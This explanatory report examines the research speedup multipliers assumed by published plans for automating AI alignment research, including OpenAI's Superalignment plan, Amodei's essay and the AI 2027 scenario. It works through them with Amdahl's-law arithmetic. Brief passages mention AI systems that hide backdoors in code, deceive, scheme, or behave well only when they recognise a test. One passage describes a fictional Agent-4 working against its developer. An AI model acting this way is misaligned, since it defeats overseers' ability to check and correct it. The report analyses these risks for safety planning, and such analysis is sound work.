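# Speedup multipliers assumed in published plans that rely on AI alignment researchers

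## What is a research speedup multiplier, and why do these plans need one?

A research speedup multiplier is how many times faster a field advances when AI systems do part of the research than when people do all of it. At a multiplier of 10, one year with AI brings as much progress as ten years without it. Several published plans for making advanced AI safe depend on such a multiplier, stated or implied, because their authors expect AI systems to do most of the safety research and to complete years of it in months.

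This safety research is alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led a new team for this work, asked how people can ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Developers already had a method that worked for weaker systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system tries something, people rate the result, and training reinforces what they rated well.

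That method breaks down once the raters can no longer judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with the OpenAI team, gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented (*IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*). A human rater would not know whether the code hides a security backdoor, and so could not reward good code or penalise bad code. Milder failures occur in systems that people use today. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), list deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own restrictions).

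### Why hand the work to AI, and why the hurry

Few people do alignment research; in 2024 Aschenbrenner counted perhaps a few dozen serious researchers. He thinks the gap between human supervisors and a superintelligence is too wide for people to close directly in any case. OpenAI planned to address this by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. In the AXRP podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said his team would train the automated researcher, which would then figure out how to align superintelligence.

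*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a later version of the plan, which runs in stages. First, a developer builds AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. The developer confirms that the agents are not scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It then uses them to build the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents, and hands over more of the research each time.

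The other motive is speed. If AI systems help to build their successors while only humans work on safety, the safety work falls behind. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that the companies fear humanity would get "left in the dust". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment, though his *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is largely about how this can fail.

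Competition between developers shortens the time further. A developer's *lead* is the calendar time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. It can use that time for safety by pausing work on capabilities, moving its people and computers to alignment, and resuming before the rival catches up. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether a fictional American company, OpenBrain, does this. OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

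Two months is a rough estimate of the time available, because DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace and needs longer to cover the same ground, but the time is still short. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* quotes the scenario's slowdown ending, in which hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the alignment work alone. Outside the scenario, Aschenbrenner also expects many years of AI advances in a few months, with little time for people to make decisions. A plan of this kind therefore needs a speedup multiplier large enough to fit years of alignment work into a lead of months.

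### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and colleagues give the clearest definition of that number in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI assistants let OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. OpenBrain therefore has a *progress multiplier* of 1.5, meaning it makes as much research progress in 1 week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives a general definition. It compares the leading AI project with an imagined copy that may not use AI to speed up its research. If the copy needs N weeks to match one week of the real project's progress, the multiplier is N. Neither project may add significant computing power during the comparison. The baseline is AI systems from 2024 or earlier, so a multiplier of 1 means research at about the 2024 pace.

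The progress multiplier is hard to raise because it includes everything that takes time, even the wait for experiments to finish. The *AI 2027* figures apply only to better algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers do not speed up in the story. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress is therefore only about 5 times as fast.

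The multiplier is also relative to how fast human researchers would make progress. Suppose that they would halve the cost of training a certain model every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days and the improvements run out after 18 to 37 days, but the total reduction in cost is the same.

A multiplier also applies to one kind of research. In this report, the *capability multiplier* is the figure for work that makes AI systems more capable, and the *alignment multiplier* is the figure for work that makes them do what people intend. The two need not be equal. OpenBrain's 1.5 is a capability multiplier.

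### Why coding 100 times faster may only double the pace

Several other numbers in this literature look like progress multipliers but are usually far larger. One is the *task speedup*, which is how much faster a single activity gets done. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI as good as the best human coders, but faster and more numerous, would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster. They forecast that the research as a whole would go 5 times faster, and they call this forecast a guess.

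The size of the AI workforce is also a poor guide to the speedup. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. That is nominally the labour of 1.5 million coders, but algorithmic progress is only 4 times as fast. Aschenbrenner expects a similar gap in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of his series, where a million times more research effort speeds up progress by a factor of about 10.

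Aschenbrenner points out that once AI has automated 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck.

A 12-week research project might consist of 6 weeks of coding and 6 weeks of waiting for experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. If coding becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.06 weeks, the rest still takes 6, and the whole project takes 6.06 weeks. A task speedup of 100 therefore gives a progress multiplier of about 2 (12 / 6.06 = 1.98). Infinitely fast coding would bring the multiplier to exactly 2.

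In general, let *u* be the *unaccelerated share*, the fraction of the original research time that AI does not shorten, and let *s* be the task speedup on everything else. Then:

**progress multiplier = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)**

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In the example, *u* is 0.5 and *s* is 100, which gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. The multiplier can't exceed 1/*u*, however large *s* is. For Aschenbrenner's job with 30% left over, the limit is 3.3. With *s* still at 100, an unaccelerated share of 10% gives a multiplier of about 9, and a share of 1% gives about 50. A multiplier of 10 requires an unaccelerated share of less than a tenth of the original time, which in the 12-week project allows at most about eight days for all the waiting, reading and deciding.

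The formula takes *u* as fixed, but optimists reasonably argue that cheap, fast labour can also change the slow part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI coders to catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop hopeless runs early and find smaller experiments that answer the same question. Aschenbrenner reports that colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding frivolous bugs and running only the informative experiments should cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. If so, part of the waiting is unnecessary, and *u* falls as the AI researchers get better.

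Some parts of research, however, have to happen at their own pace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that this is true of biology, where cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. He thinks intelligence finds ways round such limits over time but never removes them all. Experiments on AI models avoid the delays of working with living things, but they need computing power, and a developer doesn't get more of that by having more AI researchers. Much of the disagreement over multipliers is about *u*, and so far it rests mostly on argument, small surveys and informed guesses.

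### Equivalent research years

The multiplier times the calendar time for which it holds gives the time that researchers without AI would need to make the same progress. This report measures that time in *equivalent research years*. For example, two months at a multiplier of 20 equal 40 months of research without AI, or three and a third equivalent research years. If an alignment problem would take researchers without AI 40 months to solve, a two-month lead is just long enough at a multiplier of 20, but at 10 only half the work gets done.

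*AI 2027* applies the same rule with some rounding. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and at 50, about a year every week. If the multiplier changes over time, the total equivalent time is the sum of each period's length times its multiplier. The definition compares a project with the same project without AI, so 40 equivalent months means 40 months of work by that developer's own staff on its own computers, not 40 months of the whole world's research.

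### The four documents

The plans and scenarios that follow are of different kinds. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement is a company plan to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment in four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Aschenbrenner's series is a personal argument about where AI is heading. Amodei's essay describes what a good outcome might look like. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story with two alternative endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Until the story splits, OpenBrain follows what *AI 2027* calls the "Leike & Sutskever (2023) playbook", so the scenario includes OpenAI's plan and adds numbers to it.

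| Document | Date | Author | Kind | Headline figure | Stated or inferred | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment plan | July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever | Company plan | No speedup given; four years and 20% of compute | Inferred by readers | Alignment research |
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Essay series | A decade of progress in a year or less (about 10) | Stated | Algorithmic progress in AI |
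| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Amodei | Essay | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 (at least 10) | Stated | Biology and medicine |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Scenario | 1.5 in early 2026, rising to 50 by September 2027 | Stated for AI research, inferred for alignment | Algorithmic progress in AI |

The only document that targets alignment research itself gives no multiplier. The stated multipliers are for biology or for making AI more capable, so a reader who wants one for alignment has to extrapolate from those fields.

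Readers often take *AI 2027* for advice, but it calls itself a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its slowdown ending is a best guess at what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, and *AI 2027* does not endorse many of the choices in it.

Their actual recommendation is quite different. Later, in July 2026, the group called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the proposal, describe a verified deal between the United States and China and a cautious decade spent solving alignment. A decade provides ten equivalent research years even at a multiplier of 1, whereas a developer with a two-month lead would need a multiplier of 60 to get as much.

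## What speedup did OpenAI's Superalignment plan assume?

OpenAI never stated what speedup its Superalignment plan assumed. Its July 2023 announcement gave a four-year deadline and a 20% share of computing power, neither of which is a speedup. Readers have to infer one, mostly from an interview that Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, gave the same month.

OpenAI's plan for building a human-level automated alignment researcher had three parts. The team needed to find a way to train the system on work that people struggle to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging. It would then check the trained system by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

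In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would count the problem as solved only with evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. People need time to read and argue over that evidence, however fast AI systems produce it.

### Why a human-level system would be enough

OpenAI published the reasoning behind the plan about a year before it formed the team. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew a solution to alignment that would keep working as AI systems grew more capable, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed the more modest goal of building a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. That system would help align its successor, which would then continue the work.

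They had two main reasons for thinking this easier. First, the system would need human-level ability only in the fields that alignment research draws on, and they expected such a narrow system to be easier to align than a general one or one much smarter than people. Second, they believed judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could spend more and more of their time reviewing, until AI systems did "almost all of the cognitive labor".

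Leike calls such a system a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. His idea is to solve alignment only for something as smart as the researchers themselves, "and then you run that a lot". Carlsmith adopted the term but uses it for a slightly more capable system, one at or above the level of top human experts.

The speedup in this plan comes from running many copies of a human-level system. Each copy adds one researcher, and a company can buy chips to run more copies far faster than it can hire and train people.

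The 2022 post also includes an early measurement of AI help with reviewing, in which people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when a model wrote critical comments on them. This gain is useful, but the plan needs reviewers to get through vastly more work than before. According to the post, the weakest model able to help with alignment research might also be too dangerous to use without the alignment it is supposed to provide, in which case the speedup multiplier for alignment research would stay near 1.

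### The numbers Leike gave

The closest thing to a stated multiplier is in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike described handing work to the AI task by task, while people moved to the tasks it could not yet do. He said that to get a lot out of the system, he would want it to do "99 or 99.9%" of the tasks, which would give "effectively 10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output".

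That range spans a factor of 100, and Leike offered it in conversation as a rough illustration. It matches Amdahl's law if the share of tasks equals the share of research time. The multiplier cannot exceed 100 if people still do 1% of the work, or 1,000 if they do 0.1%. His lowest figure, 10, is the limit at 90% automation, which he did not mention.

These are upper limits. The table shows the speedup a team gets on a 12-week project of 480 working hours when the AI's share of the work takes some time.

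| Share of the work AI does | Hours left for people | Multiplier if AI works 10 times faster | Multiplier if AI works 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

At 99.9% automation, people have about half an hour for a project that used to take them twelve weeks, including deciding whether to believe the result. Leike said that with millions of virtual workers, nobody could give detailed feedback on all the work, and people who tried would miss important bugs. AI systems would help with the checking, and people would look closely at a random sample.

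The highest multipliers therefore require people to trust a great deal of work that no person has checked. The team's main question was whether anyone could trust an automated researcher that much, and it had to answer this before the speedup could begin.

The table is also based on all tasks taking equally long, so its limits are too high if people keep the slower tasks. Suppose the hardest 1% of tasks, such as choosing what to work on, take up 10% of the time. If people keep those tasks, the speedup is limited to 10 times, even though AI does 99% of the tasks. Filan pressed Leike on this point, saying that working out what an aligned AI requires seemed a significant part of the difficulty. Leike agreed, but thought that even this work could be broken into small, self-contained tasks, with the wider goal included in the instructions for each.

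The table and Leike's percentages leave out time spent waiting for experiments, because waiting isn't a task that anyone does. If a 12-week project includes one week of computer time that nobody can shorten, its multiplier cannot exceed 12, even if AI does all the rest instantly.

He distinguished between two kinds of work. The first is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, and looking at the results. He expected AI developers to automate this regardless of what his team did, because they need it to make AI more capable. The second is answering questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, and his team's job was to automate that. On this account, AI would speed up alignment research less than capabilities research unless his team succeeded.

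Leike also thought that alignment would gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because far fewer people work on it. That holds if both fields get the same number of AI workers, since a thousand of them add proportionally more to a team of 20 than to a staff of a thousand. But if automation makes everyone in both fields ten times as productive, the smaller field stays proportionally as far behind. So the argument depends on how a company divides its computing power between the two fields.

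### Millions of virtual people

The Superalignment team had about 20 members at the time of the interview. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred. He expected the growth to come from "millions of virtual people", meaning AI equivalents of OpenAI employees.

He also considered the case in which AI systems start to improve very quickly, which he thought reasonably likely. To keep up, he said, one would want automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". The two remarks are consistent if he meant years of one person's work. Doing a thousand such years of work in a week would take 52,000 people, and a million copies working at human speed would do about 19,000 years' worth.

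The labour of 52,000 people is 2,600 times that of a team of 20. The progress multiplier would be far smaller, because the copies would duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and compete for the same computers. Leike did not estimate how much smaller. Treating his phrase as a progress multiplier would be a serious misreading, because it would mean that the team made a thousand years of its usual progress every week, a multiplier of 52,000.

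### What the four years imply

Four years from the announcement was mid-2027. Leike said he and his colleagues wanted a goal that was very ambitious but felt achievable, and a date early enough for the result to be useful if AI progressed quickly. He did not derive the date from an estimate of how much research the problem needs. If AI models were still too weak to do alignment research by then, the project would take longer, but superintelligence would also be further off.

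He said that after two years the team should know which techniques it could use to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. After three years, the automated researcher should be mostly finished. That leaves about one year to use it to solve the alignment of superintelligence.

To get a multiplier from this timetable, a reader has to supply the missing quantity: the number of years, *R*, that the same team would need without AI. Assume that the first three years go at the normal pace. This is reasonable for the start of the period at least, since Leike's team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research tasks and found it not very useful. Those years contribute three equivalent research years, and the automated researcher has to contribute the rest in the fourth:

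**multiplier needed in the final year = *R* − 3**

| Years needed without AI (*R*) | Average multiplier over the four years | Multiplier needed if the researcher is ready after 3 years | Multiplier needed if it is ready after 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 7 | 13 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 27 | 53 |
| 100 | 25 | 97 | 193 |

The average understates how hard the plan is, because nearly all of the acceleration has to happen at the end. Finishing the automated researcher six months late roughly doubles the multiplier needed afterwards, and finishing it a year late leaves no time for any speedup to help.

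With a multiplier of 10 in the final year, the team could finish a problem that would take 13 years without AI, and with a multiplier of 1,000, one that would take 1,003 years. Leike's range of multipliers covers both a fairly ordinary research problem and one that would take far longer than any human career. He also said that people disagreed widely about how hard alignment is.

Leike's confidence in the plan doesn't narrow the range much either. He gave 85% odds that some version of it would align superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before, but he attached no date. A play-money prediction market that Filan mentioned stood at 15%, but as Leike pointed out, that market was about whether the team would succeed within four years, which could be much harder.

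### What happened to the 20%

The plan's main resource was computing power, which Leike spoke of wanting to turn into alignment. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it already had or had ordered. Leike said the company wanted a share large enough to show that it was serious but small enough that it could keep training leading models. He did not know how much the work would need.

Kahn (2024), in the May Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share. His sources, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, told him that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for the spare capacity that researchers can ask for between quarterly budgets.

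One of these people said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference in what the team could run at any one time. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year. That last reading could make sense for this plan, since the team would have needed the most computing power once it had an automated researcher to run. But the sources said the team could not get enough chips even for its early experiments.

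All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike, however, wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than eleven months into the four-year plan, and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

The team's failure is relevant to whether a company would give an automated researcher enough computing power, but not to how much one would speed up alignment research, because the team never had one to run. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* argues that AI companies already assign most of their human workers to making AI more capable, and that there is little reason to expect a different split once the workers are human-level AI systems.

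The Superalignment team already had researchers and was asking for chips, which makes it less convincing for a company to argue that good alignment researchers are scarce and that AI copies would end the scarcity. Automated researchers would also need chips, both to run and to do their experiments.

### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI set new goals in autumn 2025. According to The Information, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said on a livestream that OpenAI expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028.

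OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, that it had met the first goal, a research intern. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on many of the longer tasks. The goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

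Leike's timetable called for OpenAI to mostly finish the automated alignment researcher by mid-2026 and solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. OpenAI now expects to have its automated researcher about eight months after mid-2027. The two goals are only loosely comparable, because the new one is to automate AI research in general. OpenAI says such a system could also work on safety and alignment, and gives this as one reason for building it.

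OpenAI attaches no speedup of safety work to either goal, and the September post contains no deadline for solving alignment and no reserved share of computing power. A reader of the 2023 plan could divide an assumed amount of research by four years to get a required rate, but the new goals don't allow that calculation. OpenAI also writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

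Two days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki himself hoped for a slowdown. More time would lower the multiplier that alignment needs. In the example of a problem that takes 30 years without AI, a second year with the automated researcher would cut the required multiplier from 27 to 13.5.

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The company warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and computing power is limited. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, whereas Leike's 99.9% would have to include most high-level planning.

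The main finding about safety in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on November 18, 2026, is that the documented time people spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. New hires and researchers moving over from other areas account for the increase. The added time may well speed up safety research, but it doesn't count toward the alignment multiplier because the speedup wouldn't come from AI.

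The agents' workload had also grown, to 5.7 agent-days per researcher per day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that more activity does not by itself show faster scientific progress. OpenAI had also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. iXBT reports that the safety researchers credited every main idea to people and said the models had helped carry out those ideas.

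## What does Anthropic's claim that AI will compress decades into years say about safety research?

The claim is about biology and medicine, and it is weak evidence about safety research. Amodei does not apply his figure to alignment. Three Anthropic documents published between 2023 and 2026 discuss speeding up safety research, but none contains an alignment multiplier.

OpenAI gave a deadline without any reasoning about speed. Amodei explains at length where his figure comes from, so readers can check whether his reasoning also applies to alignment. Some of it does, but not the parts an alignment plan needs most.

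### How Amodei gets to about 10

Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Pairing the low ends of the two ranges (50 / 5) or the high ends (100 / 10) gives a progress multiplier of 10. Other pairings give multipliers as low as 5 (50 / 10) or as high as 20 (100 / 5).

The predicted compression of decades into years begins only once "powerful AI" exists. Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

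He rejects two extreme views of what such a system would do for science. One is that it would solve every problem within days, which he thinks ignores the time needed to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that a shortage of data or social obstacles would hold science back so much that extra intelligence would add very little. He takes this worry seriously, and credits it to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, but can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

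To find an answer in between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

He lists five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, including cells, hardware and other people. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is that some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. The fourth is laws and habits that slow things down, such as the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

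Most of these limits apply to biology, but Amodei still expects a large speedup there because he thinks a tiny number of discoveries drive the field. They are mostly tools and techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, and biologists make about one a year. He estimates that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology, and he believes the rest mostly follows from them.

He argues that these discoveries could come faster because they depend on talent more than on money or long experiments. The same few people often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often small ones that few people thought promising. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue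 many at once. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least 10 times as often.

Extending the speedup from the discoveries to all of biology also assumes that everything else in the field follows from them. If the discoveries accounted for half of the field's progress and the other half continued at its old pace, making them 10 times as often would give a multiplier of 5.5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). To reach 10, the other half would have to speed up just as much. He acknowledges that these assumptions are guesses and that any of them could be wrong.

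### Why the length of time matters

Amodei is also open to the idea that AI could bring 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a multiplier of 100 to 200. But he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, although that is a multiplier of 100 too.

These views are consistent because many experiments can't start until the previous one finishes. AI can run many projects in parallel, but each project still takes as long as its chain of experiments.

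For example, suppose every project needs six experiments in a row, each lasting two months. A lab that runs 100 projects at once instead of one finishes 100 times as many in a year. After two months, though, it has finished only the first experiment of each project. A multiplier that holds on average over ten years may therefore be far too high for the first two months.

Amodei's multiplier of 10 is an average over 5 to 10 years. Leike's timetable left only about one year for the automated researcher to do its work, and the company in *AI 2027* has a lead of only about two months. Even if alignment research were exactly like biology, Amodei's argument would not support using a multiplier of 10 in alignment plans that short.

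### The essay takes alignment for granted

When Amodei lists human constraints, he adds that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He therefore assumes that the millions of AI biologists he describes are aligned before they start work.

A plan for automated alignment research can't start with AI that is already aligned, because alignment is what the research is supposed to achieve. It could start with weaker systems that people have better reason to trust, as OpenAI proposed. But Amodei's estimate is for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and a system about as good as an ordinary researcher might speed up research much less.

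Amodei also sets aside research on AI itself. He says in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that limits other than intelligence will eventually hold this back. He is interested in those limits because they determine the speed of science outside AI. The footnote gives no multiplier for capabilities or alignment research.

### What Anthropic has published about speeding up safety research

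Anthropic aimed to speed up safety research before the essay was published. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that one of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate" this work, which means speeding it up relative to other research, but it did not say by how much. The goal doesn't depend on automation, since hiring more safety researchers would also count.

Anthropic would have had difficulty setting a target because it did not know how much research was needed. It considered cases ranging from an optimistic one, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, to a pessimistic one, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable. An alignment multiplier can determine whether alignment succeeds only in the cases between these extremes, since a multiplier of 1 is enough if alignment is easy, and faster research can at best provide earlier evidence for stopping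 if it is impossible.

Anthropic came closer to measuring a speedup in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which copies of its AI model Claude outperformed two human researchers on one alignment problem. The company concluded that Claude can "meaningfully increase the rate of experimentation" in alignment research, but did not derive a multiplier for the field from this result. It cautioned that it had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective score.

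Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a multiplier for employees' output rather than for research progress. In a March poll of 130 employees from across the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The article gives no separate figure for employees who work on safety.

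The article also considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic is "least certain about" whether and how the alignment problem gets solved in that future. Models might find solutions that people have not, or the rare misbehaviour in today's models could grow with each generation until people lose control. A speedup multiplier is a poor guide to the second possibility, because the AI researchers would become less trustworthy as they became faster.

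Anthropic's other published number is a capability multiplier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic uses the threshold as a warning level, not as a promise that safety research will also go twice as fast.

Doubling the pace of AI progress makes the safety problem harder, because capability gains that would have taken two years arrive in one and alignment researchers have half as long to prepare for them. They need an alignment multiplier of 2 to get as much done before a given model exists as they would have without acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’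 on AI improving*.

### Which of biology's limits apply to alignment

The speed of the outside world limits alignment research much less than it limits biology. Most alignment experiments train and test AI models on computers, so researchers don't have to grow cells or follow patients for years. Amodei makes a similar point about neuroscience, writing that experiments on artificial neural networks are much easier than experiments on real ones, which often require cutting into an animal's brain. He allows about a year from start to finish even for a drug that works very well, whereas Anthropic's automated alignment researchers finished their main experiment in five days.

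Based on this limit alone, alignment research should speed up more than biology. It also has no equivalent of clinical trials, with their regulators and paperwork. Physical laws constrain both fields, so they make little difference to the comparison.

Researchers can produce as much data about today's models as they can pay for, but they also need to know how future models will behave. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that many of its most serious safety concerns might arise only with systems near human level, and that it is difficult or impossible to make progress on them without access to such systems. However many AI alignment researchers there are, they can't replace that access by working harder on weaker models. They have to wait for the new model, and once it exists they may have little time to study it before the next one arrives.

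Results from weaker models also don't always carry over to stronger ones. The best method that Claude found on small models produced no statistically significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial was an early one that tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

Complexity might hinder alignment research less than it hinders biology. Amodei describes how hard it is to isolate one biological effect from the 10,000 other things going on in a cell. Researchers can record any number inside a neural network and change it to see what happens, which no biologist can do with a living brain. But they still have to work out what the numbers mean. Anthropic called its attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks a "big, risky bet".

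Alignment's biggest disadvantage compared with biology is that it is harder to tell when something has worked. Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a huge study. A drug with a large effect gets through much faster. A very good alignment method has no such advantage, because success means that something bad does not happen, and a better method makes the failures researchers have to look for rarer.

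Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if *n* independent tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about three million tasks without a failure. Computers can run that many, but the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

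A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Anthropic expected some of its methods to produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests. This could mean that alignment was easy, or that the models were pretending to be aligned. The company thought it would be nearly impossible to tell these cases apart without understanding what happens inside the model, and very difficult even then.

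Judging the results of alignment research is slow and uncertain. Anthropic writes that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research, and that the main bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them. AI systems might also produce what it calls "alien science", ideas that people find hard to verify.

AI does not speed up such checking as long as people have to do it themselves. If checking takes 20% of the original research time, for example, the alignment multiplier cannot exceed 5.

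Amodei is optimistic about biology because he thinks most of its big discoveries are independent, so AI systems can work on hundreds of them at once. Alignment research may depend more on doing things in order. Anthropic says that several of its later methods would not have been possible without earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The staged plan for automating alignment is also sequential by design, since each generation of AI systems has to be safe enough to use before it can help with the next.

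Biology therefore gives no clear answer. We should expect a multiplier above 10 if slow experiments are the main obstacle to alignment research, but one well below 10 if the main obstacle is judging the results. The second view seems more plausible, at least for deciding whether a powerful model is safe, because an undetected mistake there would do the most harm.

### Amodei's request for another year or two

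By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought safety research could keep up at the current pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He called on the industry to slow down. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

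Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to be worth studying for these risks. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but calls current models a "gold mine of insight". He would use the extra time from a slowdown for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), more testing, and better day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

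Extra time yields more research when the alignment multiplier is higher. Two extra years bring four equivalent research years at a multiplier of 2, and twenty at a multiplier of 10. His wanting more time therefore doesn't mean he expects a low multiplier, since someone who expects a very productive automated alignment researcher also has a good reason to want more time to use it.

The request does show that Amodei is unwilling to rely on acceleration alone. If he were confident that alignment research would speed up enough to keep pace with capabilities, he would not need the extra year.

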